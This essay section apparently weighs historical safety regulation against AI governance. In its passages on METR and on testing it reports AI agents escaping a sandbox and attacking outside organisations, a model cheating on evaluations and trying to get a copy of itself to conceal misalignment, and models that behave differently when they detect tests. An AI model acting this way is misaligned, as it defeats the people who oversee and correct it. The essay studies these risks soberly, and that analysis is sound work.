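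The economist Lori Bennear describes a political version of this in *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret* (2017). After a crisis, people ask why nobody did more to prevent it. Bennear gives the example of Hurricane Katrina, where an inquiry found that engineers had designed the New Orleans levees for a "standard" hurricane and not for the worst ones. Every levee has to be designed to some limit, so that finding is less damning than it sounds.

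The best reply to the charge of hindsight is to rely on documents from before the disaster. Applegate's memo about the DC-10, Dunn's about the relief valves and the measurement at Ignalina all recorded the danger in advance. But investigators who read a company's files after a crash are looking for the memo that was right, and they have little reason to count the equally confident memos that were wrong. Old documents can therefore show that somebody recognised the fix, but not how easily a manager could have distinguished that warning from the mistaken ones.

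The largest independent collection of cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, two volumes published in 2001 and 2013 on hazards such as asbestos, overfishing and leaded petrol. The agency, an EU body, asked its authors when the first credible warning came and when anyone acted on it. *Twelve late lessons*, the concluding chapter of the first volume, reports that the gap between warning and action was often decades and in some cases more than a century, and that in many cases adequate information existed well before regulators took decisive action. Because the agency worried about hindsight, it asked authors to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times", according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

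This is useful support for premise 1, with two reservations. First, the agency measured from the first warning about a hazard, which did not always come with a fix. For asbestos, the fix was to stop using it or keep the dust away from people, and that could have started soon after the warnings of 1898, but other hazards had no good substitute when the first warning came. Second, the contributors weren't neutral. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) explains that it approached people who had already studied their case extensively, and some of them may have spent years arguing that officials should act.

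The concluding chapter also distinguishes two kinds of ignorance, which helps to show where premise 1 applies. In "institutional ignorance", someone has the relevant knowledge but the people making the decision don't, so better communication can fix it. In "societal ignorance", nobody has the knowledge, and only research can provide it. Three Mile Island was a case of institutional ignorance, since several engineers understood the problem and the operators didn't. The Comet was mostly a case of societal ignorance.

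A deeper problem is that institutions helped create the fix in several cases, such as steam gauges and the substitutes for CFCs, whereas premise 1 assumes the fix already existed and only had to be adopted. For the harder uses of CFCs, the requirement came before the fix, so the adoption lag was in a sense negative. This makes institutions more important than the argument suggests, but it also makes premise 1 less accurate. A better premise would be that people usually had enough of a fix to start with, and that requiring it gave them reasons to find the rest.

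### Did institutions decide whether people used it?

The strongest evidence for premise 2 comes from comparisons in which the institutions changed while the technology stayed roughly the same. The strong steamboat Act had a measurable effect, unlike the weak one. State laws got Americans to wear the belts already in their cars. Peach Bottom's managers gave way only after the NRC had closed their plant. American regulators kept thalidomide off the market while West German patients took it.

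In three of these four cases, an official could withhold something the company badly wanted, such as a licence to carry passengers or permission to sell a drug, without waiting for another accident or proving wrongdoing in court. Seat belts were different because the law had to influence millions of drivers, and a fine was enough to do that.

These comparisons are fairly good evidence that institutions changed how many people died. They are weaker evidence that we can identify the conditions under which institutions succeed. The argument about AI also requires this, because somebody has to look for those conditions before knowing the outcome. The histories of these industries suggest many conditions, including prior approval, independent experts, real penalties, a way to report near misses, and a fixed deadline. But historians compiled this list after seeing who succeeded, and with so many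 conditions and so few cases, some combination was bound to fit the outcomes.

Two cases fit the pattern badly. Davis-Besse had expert inspectors, penalties and a public regulator, yet its reactor's lid still came close to failing. Fukushima Daiichi and Onagawa had the same national regulator and rules, but Fukushima Daiichi melted down while Onagawa sheltered people from the tsunami. The difference came from inside the companies, and at Onagawa much of it came from one stubborn former executive. Companies are institutions too, so this doesn't refute premise 2, but someone who knew only the regulations would have expected the two plants to do about equally well.

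A fair test would require someone to write down the conditions in advance, score a new set of industries without seeing their accident records, and then compare the scores with those records. Nobody seems to have done this.

### Disasters as triggers

In five of the six rows of the table, the requirement followed a disaster. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) traces this pattern back to nineteenth-century mining accidents, railway accidents and cholera. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist, calls such disasters focusing events. They are sudden, rare and harmful, and the public and officials learn of them at about the same time, so officials can't decide in private whether there is a problem.

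Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) links news coverage and heavy damage to more attention to the problems a disaster reveals, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's short summary of his work, *Thomas A. Birkland*. His *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) proposes that policy improves as experience builds up over several events. That fits the history of collision warning, which Congress required only after a series of collisions.

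But attention doesn't always lead to a law, and there is less evidence than most people assume that disasters lead to laws. In *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) quote a complaint that the idea is so widely held that it "remains virtually unexamined". They suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have produced no significant change in regulation, and that Congress created the 1990 programme against acid rain without a preceding crisis. They also say that they chose cases in which some change typically did follow, so their work can explain how disasters lead to new rules but not how often.

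The broadest statistical test, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), found no link between policy change and floods, storms and other natural disasters in 85 countries. Each government had scored its own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 measures for reducing disaster risk. The paper compared the change in these scores between 2007–11 and 2011–15 with the number and severity of disasters in the earlier period, relative to each country's own history. The correlation was very weak and slightly negative. Australia's death rate from such disasters was almost three times its usual level and Canada's was less than half its usual level, but neither government reported much change in policy.

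The study has limitations. Governments rated themselves, and a government might rate itself more honestly after a bad disaster, which would hide a real improvement. Eight years is also short compared with the 14 between the two steamboat Acts. And unlike a technology, a storm has no manufacturer that a regulator could fine. Still, the study casts serious doubt on the idea that disasters reliably lead to reform, and the Washington collision of 2025 adds to that doubt.

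How legislators respond to a disaster also matters. *Recalibrating Risk* (Wiener, 2014) lists possible responses to a crisis, including replacing officials, requiring disclosure, leaving the problem to insurers, tightening standards, raising penalties and reorganising agencies. After the *Moselle*, Congress mostly raised penalties, and little changed. In 1852 it tightened the standards. The main requirement, a pressure test, had been in a Senate committee's report since 1840. Disasters seem to lead to the most improvement when someone has already worked out which reforms to ask for.

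### The same cases give 12 percent or 88 percent

One could try to turn this record into a probability by scoring each case twice. A case passes on early control if institutions brought the hazard under control before its first major disaster, and on eventual control if they did so at any time. All six cases in the table fail on early control but arguably pass on eventual control.

The usual formula for such small samples is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun would rise tomorrow. After s successes in n cases, the chance that the next case succeeds is

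(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Yudkowsky and Cotton-Barratt derive the rule from two assumptions in *Laplace's Rule of Succession*. Every case has the same unknown chance f of success, independently of the others, and every value of f between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any cases are seen. After s successes in n cases, the probability of each value of f is proportional to fˢ(1 − f)ⁿ⁻ˢ, and the average of f is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real record.

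| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early control, six cases | (0 + 1) / (6 + 2) | 12.5 percent |
| Eventual control, six cases | (6 + 1) / (6 + 2) | 87.5 percent |
| Early control, with thalidomide, CFCs and the year-2000 repairs added as successes | (3 + 1) / (9 + 2) | 36 percent |

A pessimist can quote about 12 percent and an optimist about 88 percent from the same six histories. Neither number is a forecast.

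The choice of cases determined the early-control figure. Most of these hazards are famous because they led to disasters, so a list of famous hazards was always going to score close to zero. The three extra cases were included because somebody acted early, which biases the figure upward. Adding three more like them would raise it to 7/14, or 50 percent, without any change in how often hazards are controlled early. The scoring is also generous, since it counts thalidomide as a success despite the children it harmed in Europe.

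The score also fits some hazards poorly. Cars had no first major disaster, because crashes kill people one or two at a time. Calling cars a failure of early control seems right, but that is a judgement about a century of ordinary crashes rather than a fact one can look up.

Whether a hazard was eventually controlled is too easy a test, because it sets no deadline and no standard for what counts as control. The Soviet Union passes even though it changed its control rods only after Chernobyl exploded. Cars also pass, but more than 40,000 people died on American roads in 2022, and a stricter scorer could reasonably say that the hazard isn't under control. Changing only the score for cars to a fail would lower the pass rate from 88 to 75 percent.

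As *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out, the formula also assigns a 50 percent chance before there is any evidence, and so tends to overestimate the chance of something that has never happened. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed giving some initial probability to the idea that the pattern has no exceptions, an approach that *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) compares with Laplace's. If one starts with a 50 percent chance that early control never happens and spreads the rest evenly as Laplace did, six failures in a row leave a probability of 1/64, or under 2 percent, which is one-eighth of what Laplace's formula gives for the same evidence.

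The result also depends on what counts as one case. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes a related fault, in which the answer changes if a forecaster divides the same stretch of time into different units. Here, one could count belts, air bags and automatic braking separately, and do the same for two aircraft and three reactor accidents. That would raise the number of failures from six to 11 and lower the estimate from 12.5 percent to about 8. The cases are also not independent. Five of the six rows are American, the same agency was responsible for two of them, and each generation of reformers borrowed from the last.

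### The cases nobody remembers

Selective coverage can badly distort a record like this. Suppose institutions control 70 of 100 hazards early and let the other 30 lead to disaster. If historians write about 90 percent of the disasters but only 5 percent of the successes, their books will describe 27 disasters and three or four successes. A reader would conclude that early control works about 11 percent of the time, when the true figure is 70 percent.

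Selection can also hide failures. Coal smoke kills people slowly and leaves no wreckage to investigate, so the deaths can continue for decades without anyone calling them a failure of regulation. It is hard to say which bias is bigger.

The European Environment Agency noticed part of this problem. All 14 cases in its 2001 volume were failures to act, so the editors also looked for precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. They invited industry representatives to suggest some, but found no suitable examples. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched more thoroughly and collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. They judged only four to be needless. About a third involved real risks, another third were scientifically unsettled, and most of the rest were either alarms that had never led to regulation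 or precautions that had created risks of their own. They concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

That conclusion is too strong. The study counted a case as a false alarm only if later science gave at least 67 percent confidence that the suspected risk wasn't there, so every unsettled case counted in favour of the regulators. Its definition also leaves out rules that address a real danger but cost far too much. Train control, for example, would not count as a false alarm at any cost, because trains do collide. And because the 88 cases came mostly from books by critics, the rate of four in 88 measures how often those critics were right, not how often regulators overreact.

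A better sample would start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as every hazard on a regulator's agenda in a given year, and follow each one. It would then include the hazards that came to nothing.

### When waiting was reasonable

Some of the delay in the table was a defensible choice about cost. Train control is the strongest example, even when injuries are counted as well as deaths. Over about 50 years, the accidents it could have prevented injured 6,883 people, or about 138 a year, according to Safety+Health. Even at a generous guess of $1 million per injury, the total benefit, including deaths prevented, is a little over $200 million a year, while the system was expected to cost about $650 million a year. The work was also slow for reasons other than reluctance. GAO, Congress's auditor, described a complex rollout that involved nearly all major rail lines and almost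 every aspect of the railways' operations.

Acting at once can also do harm, as one of Hansen and Tickner's four genuine false alarms shows. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of flu that resembled the 1918 pandemic strain, and one of them died. The government decided to vaccinate the whole country. It vaccinated 40 million people, but no epidemic followed, and the programme led to some deaths.

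One of the government's advisers suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The minutes of the meeting show no real discussion of the idea. Officials who considered it privately thought distributing the vaccine would take too long. Their concern was reasonable, because in the 1957 epidemic only about a quarter of the doses had reached anyone before the main outbreaks. Even so, a stockpile would have kept most of the protection while officials found out whether the danger was real.

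The better delays in the table also differ from the worse ones in whether anybody was using the time to learn something that could change the decision. Engineers spent the 1970s finding a better collision warning than the designs of the 1960s. Chernobyl's designers, by contrast, already had a remedy in 1983 and had promised to apply it.

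## Where AI differs from the earlier hazards

The argument's third premise is that a middle-difficulty AI problem resembles the older hazards in the respects that matter. People who worked on boilers and aircraft could make a mistake and try again, usually had years to do so, and could test whether a fix worked. Developers of advanced AI may not have these advantages, but they do have some that boiler makers and car companies lacked, which critics of the comparison tend to leave out.

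### If the first serious failure is the last

Steamboat boilers on the western rivers exploded 251 times between 1834 and 1860. People died, but the trade carried on, and Congress could replace a weak law with a stronger one. The argument from irreversible failure is that people may not get that chance with AI, because a system capable enough to escape human control could also stop them from correcting the mistake.

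Hubinger and Dickens disagree about how much this matters if alignment turns out to be easy. In Hubinger's easy case, every fault is easy to detect. He writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that developers are "very much up to that challenge" but could still fail, which he says would be particularly embarrassing.

Dickens replied in January 2026 with a thought experiment. In 1769 the French engineer Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle, apparently without brakes, and he is said to have driven it into a wall. Dickens asks readers to imagine building such a vehicle in 1765, knowing that a serious mistake will kill them. The engineering is no harder than it was for Cugnot, but the builder has to think of brakes before a crash shows the need for them.

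Dickens describes two ways this could happen with AI. Developers might align one model and then find that their methods fail on its more capable successor, because of problems they could have fixed if they had been able to tinker with it first. Or a company might know how to align its model but skip the work because a rival is close behind. He estimates off the cuff that there is a 10 percent chance that misaligned AI causes human extinction even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to much more capable systems.

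Dickens and Hubinger are partly arguing about different cases. In Dickens's first story the new model hides its faults from the tests, which Hubinger's easy case rules out by definition. Hidden faults are also among Hubinger's reasons for thinking that alignment might be as hard as Apollo. They do disagree about the company that skips work it knows how to do. Hubinger may be right about what a serious developer can achieve, but we can infer little from that about other developers. The history of boilers and seat belts mostly supports Dickens here, since people often did without fixes that were cheap and well understood.

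Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect the first AI system much smarter than humanity to kill everyone, and they use nuclear reactors to explain why aligning it would be so hard. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the similarity as a self-amplifying process that can escalate faster than people can respond, with little margin for error. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the problem to space probes, whose defects often appear only after launch, and to computer security, which has to hold against an intelligent opponent looking for unusual cases.

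The control-rod effect that had looked small at Ignalina later blew apart a reactor at Chernobyl. But physicists knew the threshold at which a reaction runs away and could calculate how close a reactor might come to it. Nobody knows whether AI has a comparable threshold or how to measure the distance to it. That puts AI developers in a worse position than reactor designers, but the comparison with reactors can't establish that AI has such a threshold.

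The main counterargument is that smaller failures may come first. Kraus expects visible disruptions on the way to superhuman AI, and thinks developers could use each generation of models to make the next one safer. One limited failure has already happened. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face over several days. METR, which tests AI models and investigates incidents, was then able to study what the agents had done.

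Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI system weak enough to test safely operates under different conditions from one that could kill everyone. Relying on the same methods for both would be like expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it had passed its tests on Earth. Kraus objects that they don't clearly explain why the two should be so sharply divided. If abilities grow gradually, each new model is only slightly more capable than those developers have already studied.

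That objection is a good one, but gradual growth helps only if someone works out the cause of a limited failure and gets everyone else to act on it. The failure at Davis-Besse didn't prevent Three Mile Island, because the warnings never reached the other plants.

### Adoption lags and doubling times

An American rule required seat belts in new cars nine years after Volvo introduced its belt, and a law required collision warnings about six years after a workable system existed. AI models change much more over such periods than these earlier technologies did.

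The usual way to measure the change comes from METR, which gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person time t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this measures how difficult a task is, not how long a model can work unattended.

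In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the horizon was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven in the earlier trend. In its examples, a model from March 2024 could handle four-minute tasks, and one from two years later could handle 12-hour tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar rate for cybersecurity tasks. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and cut the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, but two newer models then beat both trends. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software data. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time had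 fallen to roughly 3.6 months.

If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 64-fold (2⁶) in two years. A model that can do a week's work would then be followed two years later by one that can do 64 weeks' work. This result depends heavily on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Estimate | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Cybersecurity tasks, November 2025 | 8-fold |
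| 7 months | Software tasks, earlier trend | 11-fold |
| 4.7 months | Cybersecurity tasks, February 2026 | 34-fold |
| 4 months | Software tasks, June 2026 | 64-fold |
| 3.6 months | Software tasks, November 2026 | About 100-fold |

It would be a mistake to compare these figures directly with the adoption lags. Nine years at four months per doubling gives a factor of more than 100 million, and nobody should extrapolate that far. A model with a horizon 64 times longer also isn't 64 times as dangerous. But a rule that takes two years to write may suit the models that existed at the start and not the ones it ends up governing. Regulators aren't always that slow. The FAA wrote its rule on ground-proximity warnings within weeks of the Virginia crash and gave airlines about a year, or roughly three doublings, to comply.

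The measurements are also less certain than the charts make them look. METR calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on the task set it used until November, and The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in that set were that long. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) said that correcting for errors in its human task times might cut the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, though it couldn't rule out anything from no cut to 60 percent. In January, METR (2026) had warned that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

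Most of these problems affect the size of the horizon more than its growth. Even if Opus 4.6 could manage only five-hour tasks, that would be 75 times the four-minute horizon of two years earlier. A more serious criticism is that the tasks are unlike real work because they are self-contained and a computer can check the answers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in practice. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

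METR's November update partly supports his view. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one test in which models had to design new evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful.

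Other evidence suggests that progress could speed up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that this is worrying because each generation arrives sooner and leaves less time to verify that it is safe before it starts helping to build the next.

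Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The 1.9 figure also comes from benchmarks, so Naam's criticism applies to it too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

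### AI as a normal technology

In their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that rapid progress in the laboratory doesn't have to mean rapid change outside it. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. Adoption is limited by how quickly people and organisations can change. Factory owners, for example, took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

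Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, which did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when independent researchers checked it. They doubt that anyone would give an AI system great power before it had worked reliably with less, because hospitals, airlines and their regulators demand evidence of reliability before they hand over control. On this view, ordinary regulation has time to work, and governments should concentrate on making society resilient instead of restricting who can develop AI.

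METR's measure of progress gives them some support. Its time horizons are for 50 or 80 percent reliability, while aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review, according to Newsroom America's summary, that he wasn't surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks. Even Anthropic, which expects much faster progress, accepts that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward.

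Some dangers from AI don't depend on public adoption, which weakens the argument that slow adoption will protect people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, not working for a customer. AI companies can also adopt their own products almost immediately. Anthropic, for example, says Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. Slow adoption therefore protects people in hospitals and aircraft much better than it protects them from a failure inside an AI company, where no outside buyer has to be convinced.

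### Telling whether the fix has worked

An engineer can test a seat belt by crashing a car with a dummy in it, because the belt works the same way in the laboratory as on the road. But an AI model may behave differently if it detects a test, so good results could mean either that it is aligned or that it has recognised the test.

Suppose an inspector thinks a model has a 20 percent chance of being misaligned, and suppose an aligned model always passes the inspector's test. If a misaligned model would pass only 10 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 2 percent. If a misaligned model can usually detect the test and passes 90 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 18 percent.

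In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and to control their pollution fully only while it lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers had added the feature on purpose, and investigators could find it in the software. An AI model could learn in training to recognise tests and behave differently during them without anyone intending it, and nobody can check for this simply by reading the model's billions of parameters.

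A recent evaluation shows how this complicates testing. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It also found that the model reasoned a good deal about the evaluation itself, and OpenAI had reported attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

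METR found it somewhat reassuring that monitoring caught clumsy misbehaviour, because it would probably also catch something worse. It said it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. This would be awkward for regulators, who would normally want to see fewer faults. METR thinks nobody can tell whether a model is evading detection from pre-release tests alone, and that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

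Hubinger's main hope is interpretability, the study of a model's internal processes. He argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that a more capable model can get better at acting aligned during a test, but won't clearly get better at doing so without thinking about the test. He also wants researchers to build misaligned models on purpose to learn which detection methods work, though the faults they plant may not resemble those that training produces by accident.

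Aviation is a partial precedent, because certification engineers can't directly test for the failure rates they need either. For software, they rely instead on tracing critical code back to its requirements, which AI developers can't do for a trained model.

### Changing designs, rival states and copies

Although Boeing had sold versions of the 737 for half a century, its regulators lost track of a late change to one system. AI companies replace their models within months and change them between releases. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in simulated attacks on small computer networks, and only the later version completed both simulations. Regulators would have learned little about the later version from a certificate for the earlier one. They could require a new test after every significant change, as they do for aircraft. METR's evaluations typically take at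 least one to two weeks, so this is possible, but Business Standard reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers.

Rivalry between states is a harder problem. Victoria lost nothing to its neighbours by making people wear seat belts. A country that slows down its AI companies may fear that a less careful rival will overtake it, leaving it with less influence over how the technology develops. Anthropic says it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same in a way everyone could verify. It admits that verification would be difficult because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

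The Montreal Protocol addressed a similar problem by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, but nobody could expect a lasting military or economic advantage from cheating on CFCs. Nuclear weapons are a closer match to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) discusses the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The later Non-Proliferation Treaty was more successful, perhaps because by then each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. Rivalry makes agreement harder but hasn't always prevented it. Some safety measures also don't slow companies down, and a government can require those without waiting for other countries.

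AI models can be copied in a way the older hazards could not. A trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run it. Nobody could duplicate a nuclear reactor overnight. Once a model's weights have been published or stolen, the company that made it can't recall them as a carmaker recalls a faulty part. Companies can keep their most dangerous models on their own computers and guard the weights closely, but these safeguards have to work every time.

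### Differences that make AI easier to govern

Only a few companies train the most capable models, far fewer than the 26 utilities whose chief executives INPO could gather in one room. METR's 2026 assessment of frontier risks involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These companies also depend on advanced chips from a concentrated supply chain. Research that Hatz reviews compares the chips to uranium, because a government can count and restrict physical objects much more easily than software. Unlike uranium, though, chips aren't radioactive, and they are harder to detect. Controlling chips is also less effective once the weights of a finished model have leaked, because running a model takes much less computing power than training it.

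A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can also change it for every user in a day, whereas cars with seat belts took many years to replace cars without them. Software in general can't be corrected that quickly. In the first weeks of an Anthropic security project, the AI model Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important systems, and Anthropic says the bottleneck is now repairing such flaws.

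Unlike a boiler, an AI model can do research on AI safety. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. Claude agents closed 97 percent in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

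The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and decided how to score the answers, but nobody knows how to score answers to the hardest parts of alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI system able to solve those parts would already be too dangerous to trust. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a useful middle stage, when models are capable enough to have good ideas and safe enough to work with. Hubinger strongly supports automating the research, but he warns that developers would first have to align the automated researcher, and that a race might leave the automated researcher too little time to finish.

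Finally, some AI executives are asking for restraint. The car industry spent years fighting the air bag, whereas OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary global slowdown in September 2026, according to The Indian Express. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. Such support helps because regulators get better information when the industry cooperates. But support for rules in general is weak evidence that a company would accept an expensive one. Carmakers paid for a campaign for seat belt laws because they hoped to avoid an air bag requirement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic was speeding up, and preparing to sell shares to the public, while Amodei, its chief executive, was calling for a slowdown.

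### Using a comparison that doesn't fit

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. These works often acknowledge large differences. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, software is hard to monitor, and governments don't agree about the risks as they did after Hiroshima. Her central finding is that the comparison can be useful anyway, because people use it in three ways that don't require close similarity:

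- It provides concepts, such as deterrence, that help people say precisely how the AI case is different.
- It offers warnings about what won't work. Several works conclude that copying the International Atomic Energy Agency would fail, and that monitoring chips would be more practical than monitoring software.
- It makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered putting all dangerous nuclear work under international control.

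The cases of boilers, cars and aircraft can be used in the same ways. A regulator who knows the MCAS story can ask who rechecks a model after a late change, whether or not AI resembles an airliner. But using these cases to estimate how likely AI's institutions are to succeed does depend on similarity. If a serious AI failure can't be undone, the eventual success of the steamboat inspectors is weak evidence about those odds.

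Hatz included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and excluded those that discussed the comparison without engaging with a nuclear case or theory. The 43 works can therefore show how researchers use the comparison, but not whether their recommendations would work.

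## AI oversight today compared with the earlier cases

The argument's fourth premise is that the institutions around AI meet some of the conditions that controlled older hazards but not others. This table compares six of those conditions with what existed for AI in early December 2026. The last column is a judgement, and someone with more faith in voluntary commitments would judge AI oversight more generously.

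| Condition | Earlier counterpart | AI in December 2026 | How close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checker able to stop a release | Steamboat licences, aircraft certificates | The EU can restrict a model, but nobody has to approve it first | Partly there, in Europe |
| Measurable standard | Boiler pressure test | Companies' own limits, no agreed pass mark | Far off |
| Mandatory reports and independent investigation | NTSB | Reporting duties in the EU and California, no public investigator | About halfway |
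| Penalties actually imposed | Closure of Peach Bottom | Large fines available, none announced | On paper only |
| Peer inspection with consequences | INPO | Proposals, and some outside evaluators with inside access | Barely begun |
| Every important developer and country | INPO's membership, the Montreal Protocol | Most leading companies, under different rules | Uneven |

### Who can stop a release

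The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, the versatile systems behind chatbots and AI agents, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the Office can demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, and require the company to fix a problem. The Office can also evaluate models before release and restrict their access to the market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

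Restricting a model resembles refusing a steamboat its licence, but a steamboat couldn't carry passengers until an inspector approved it, whereas a company can release a model in Europe unless the Commission steps in. Delay therefore favours the company, and the Commission is short of staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* puts the number working on AI safety at 40, about a tenth of the number of certification engineers at the FAA. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

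The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The Commission sent both companies further questions on 6 November, but by early December it had announced no fine or restriction.

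No American official has a comparable power. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a way for developers to show the government a new model up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that participation is voluntary and that the order explicitly rules out licensing.

Three states have passed laws on the most capable models. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. Amodei, whose company supported all three, describes them as transparency laws. They are meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, so that legislators can write more precise rules later.

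His own proposal would go further. It would require qualified third parties to test models trained with more than a set amount of computing power for risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block or reverse a release based on the results, but only for those risks and with protections against political favouritism.

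The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. Delegating testing to a private body would avoid the position of Boeing's representatives, who were the company's own employees. But testers would face some of the same pressure if developers chose and paid them. Steamboat owners paid their inspectors under the weak Act of 1838, and Congress moved that cost to the government in 1852.

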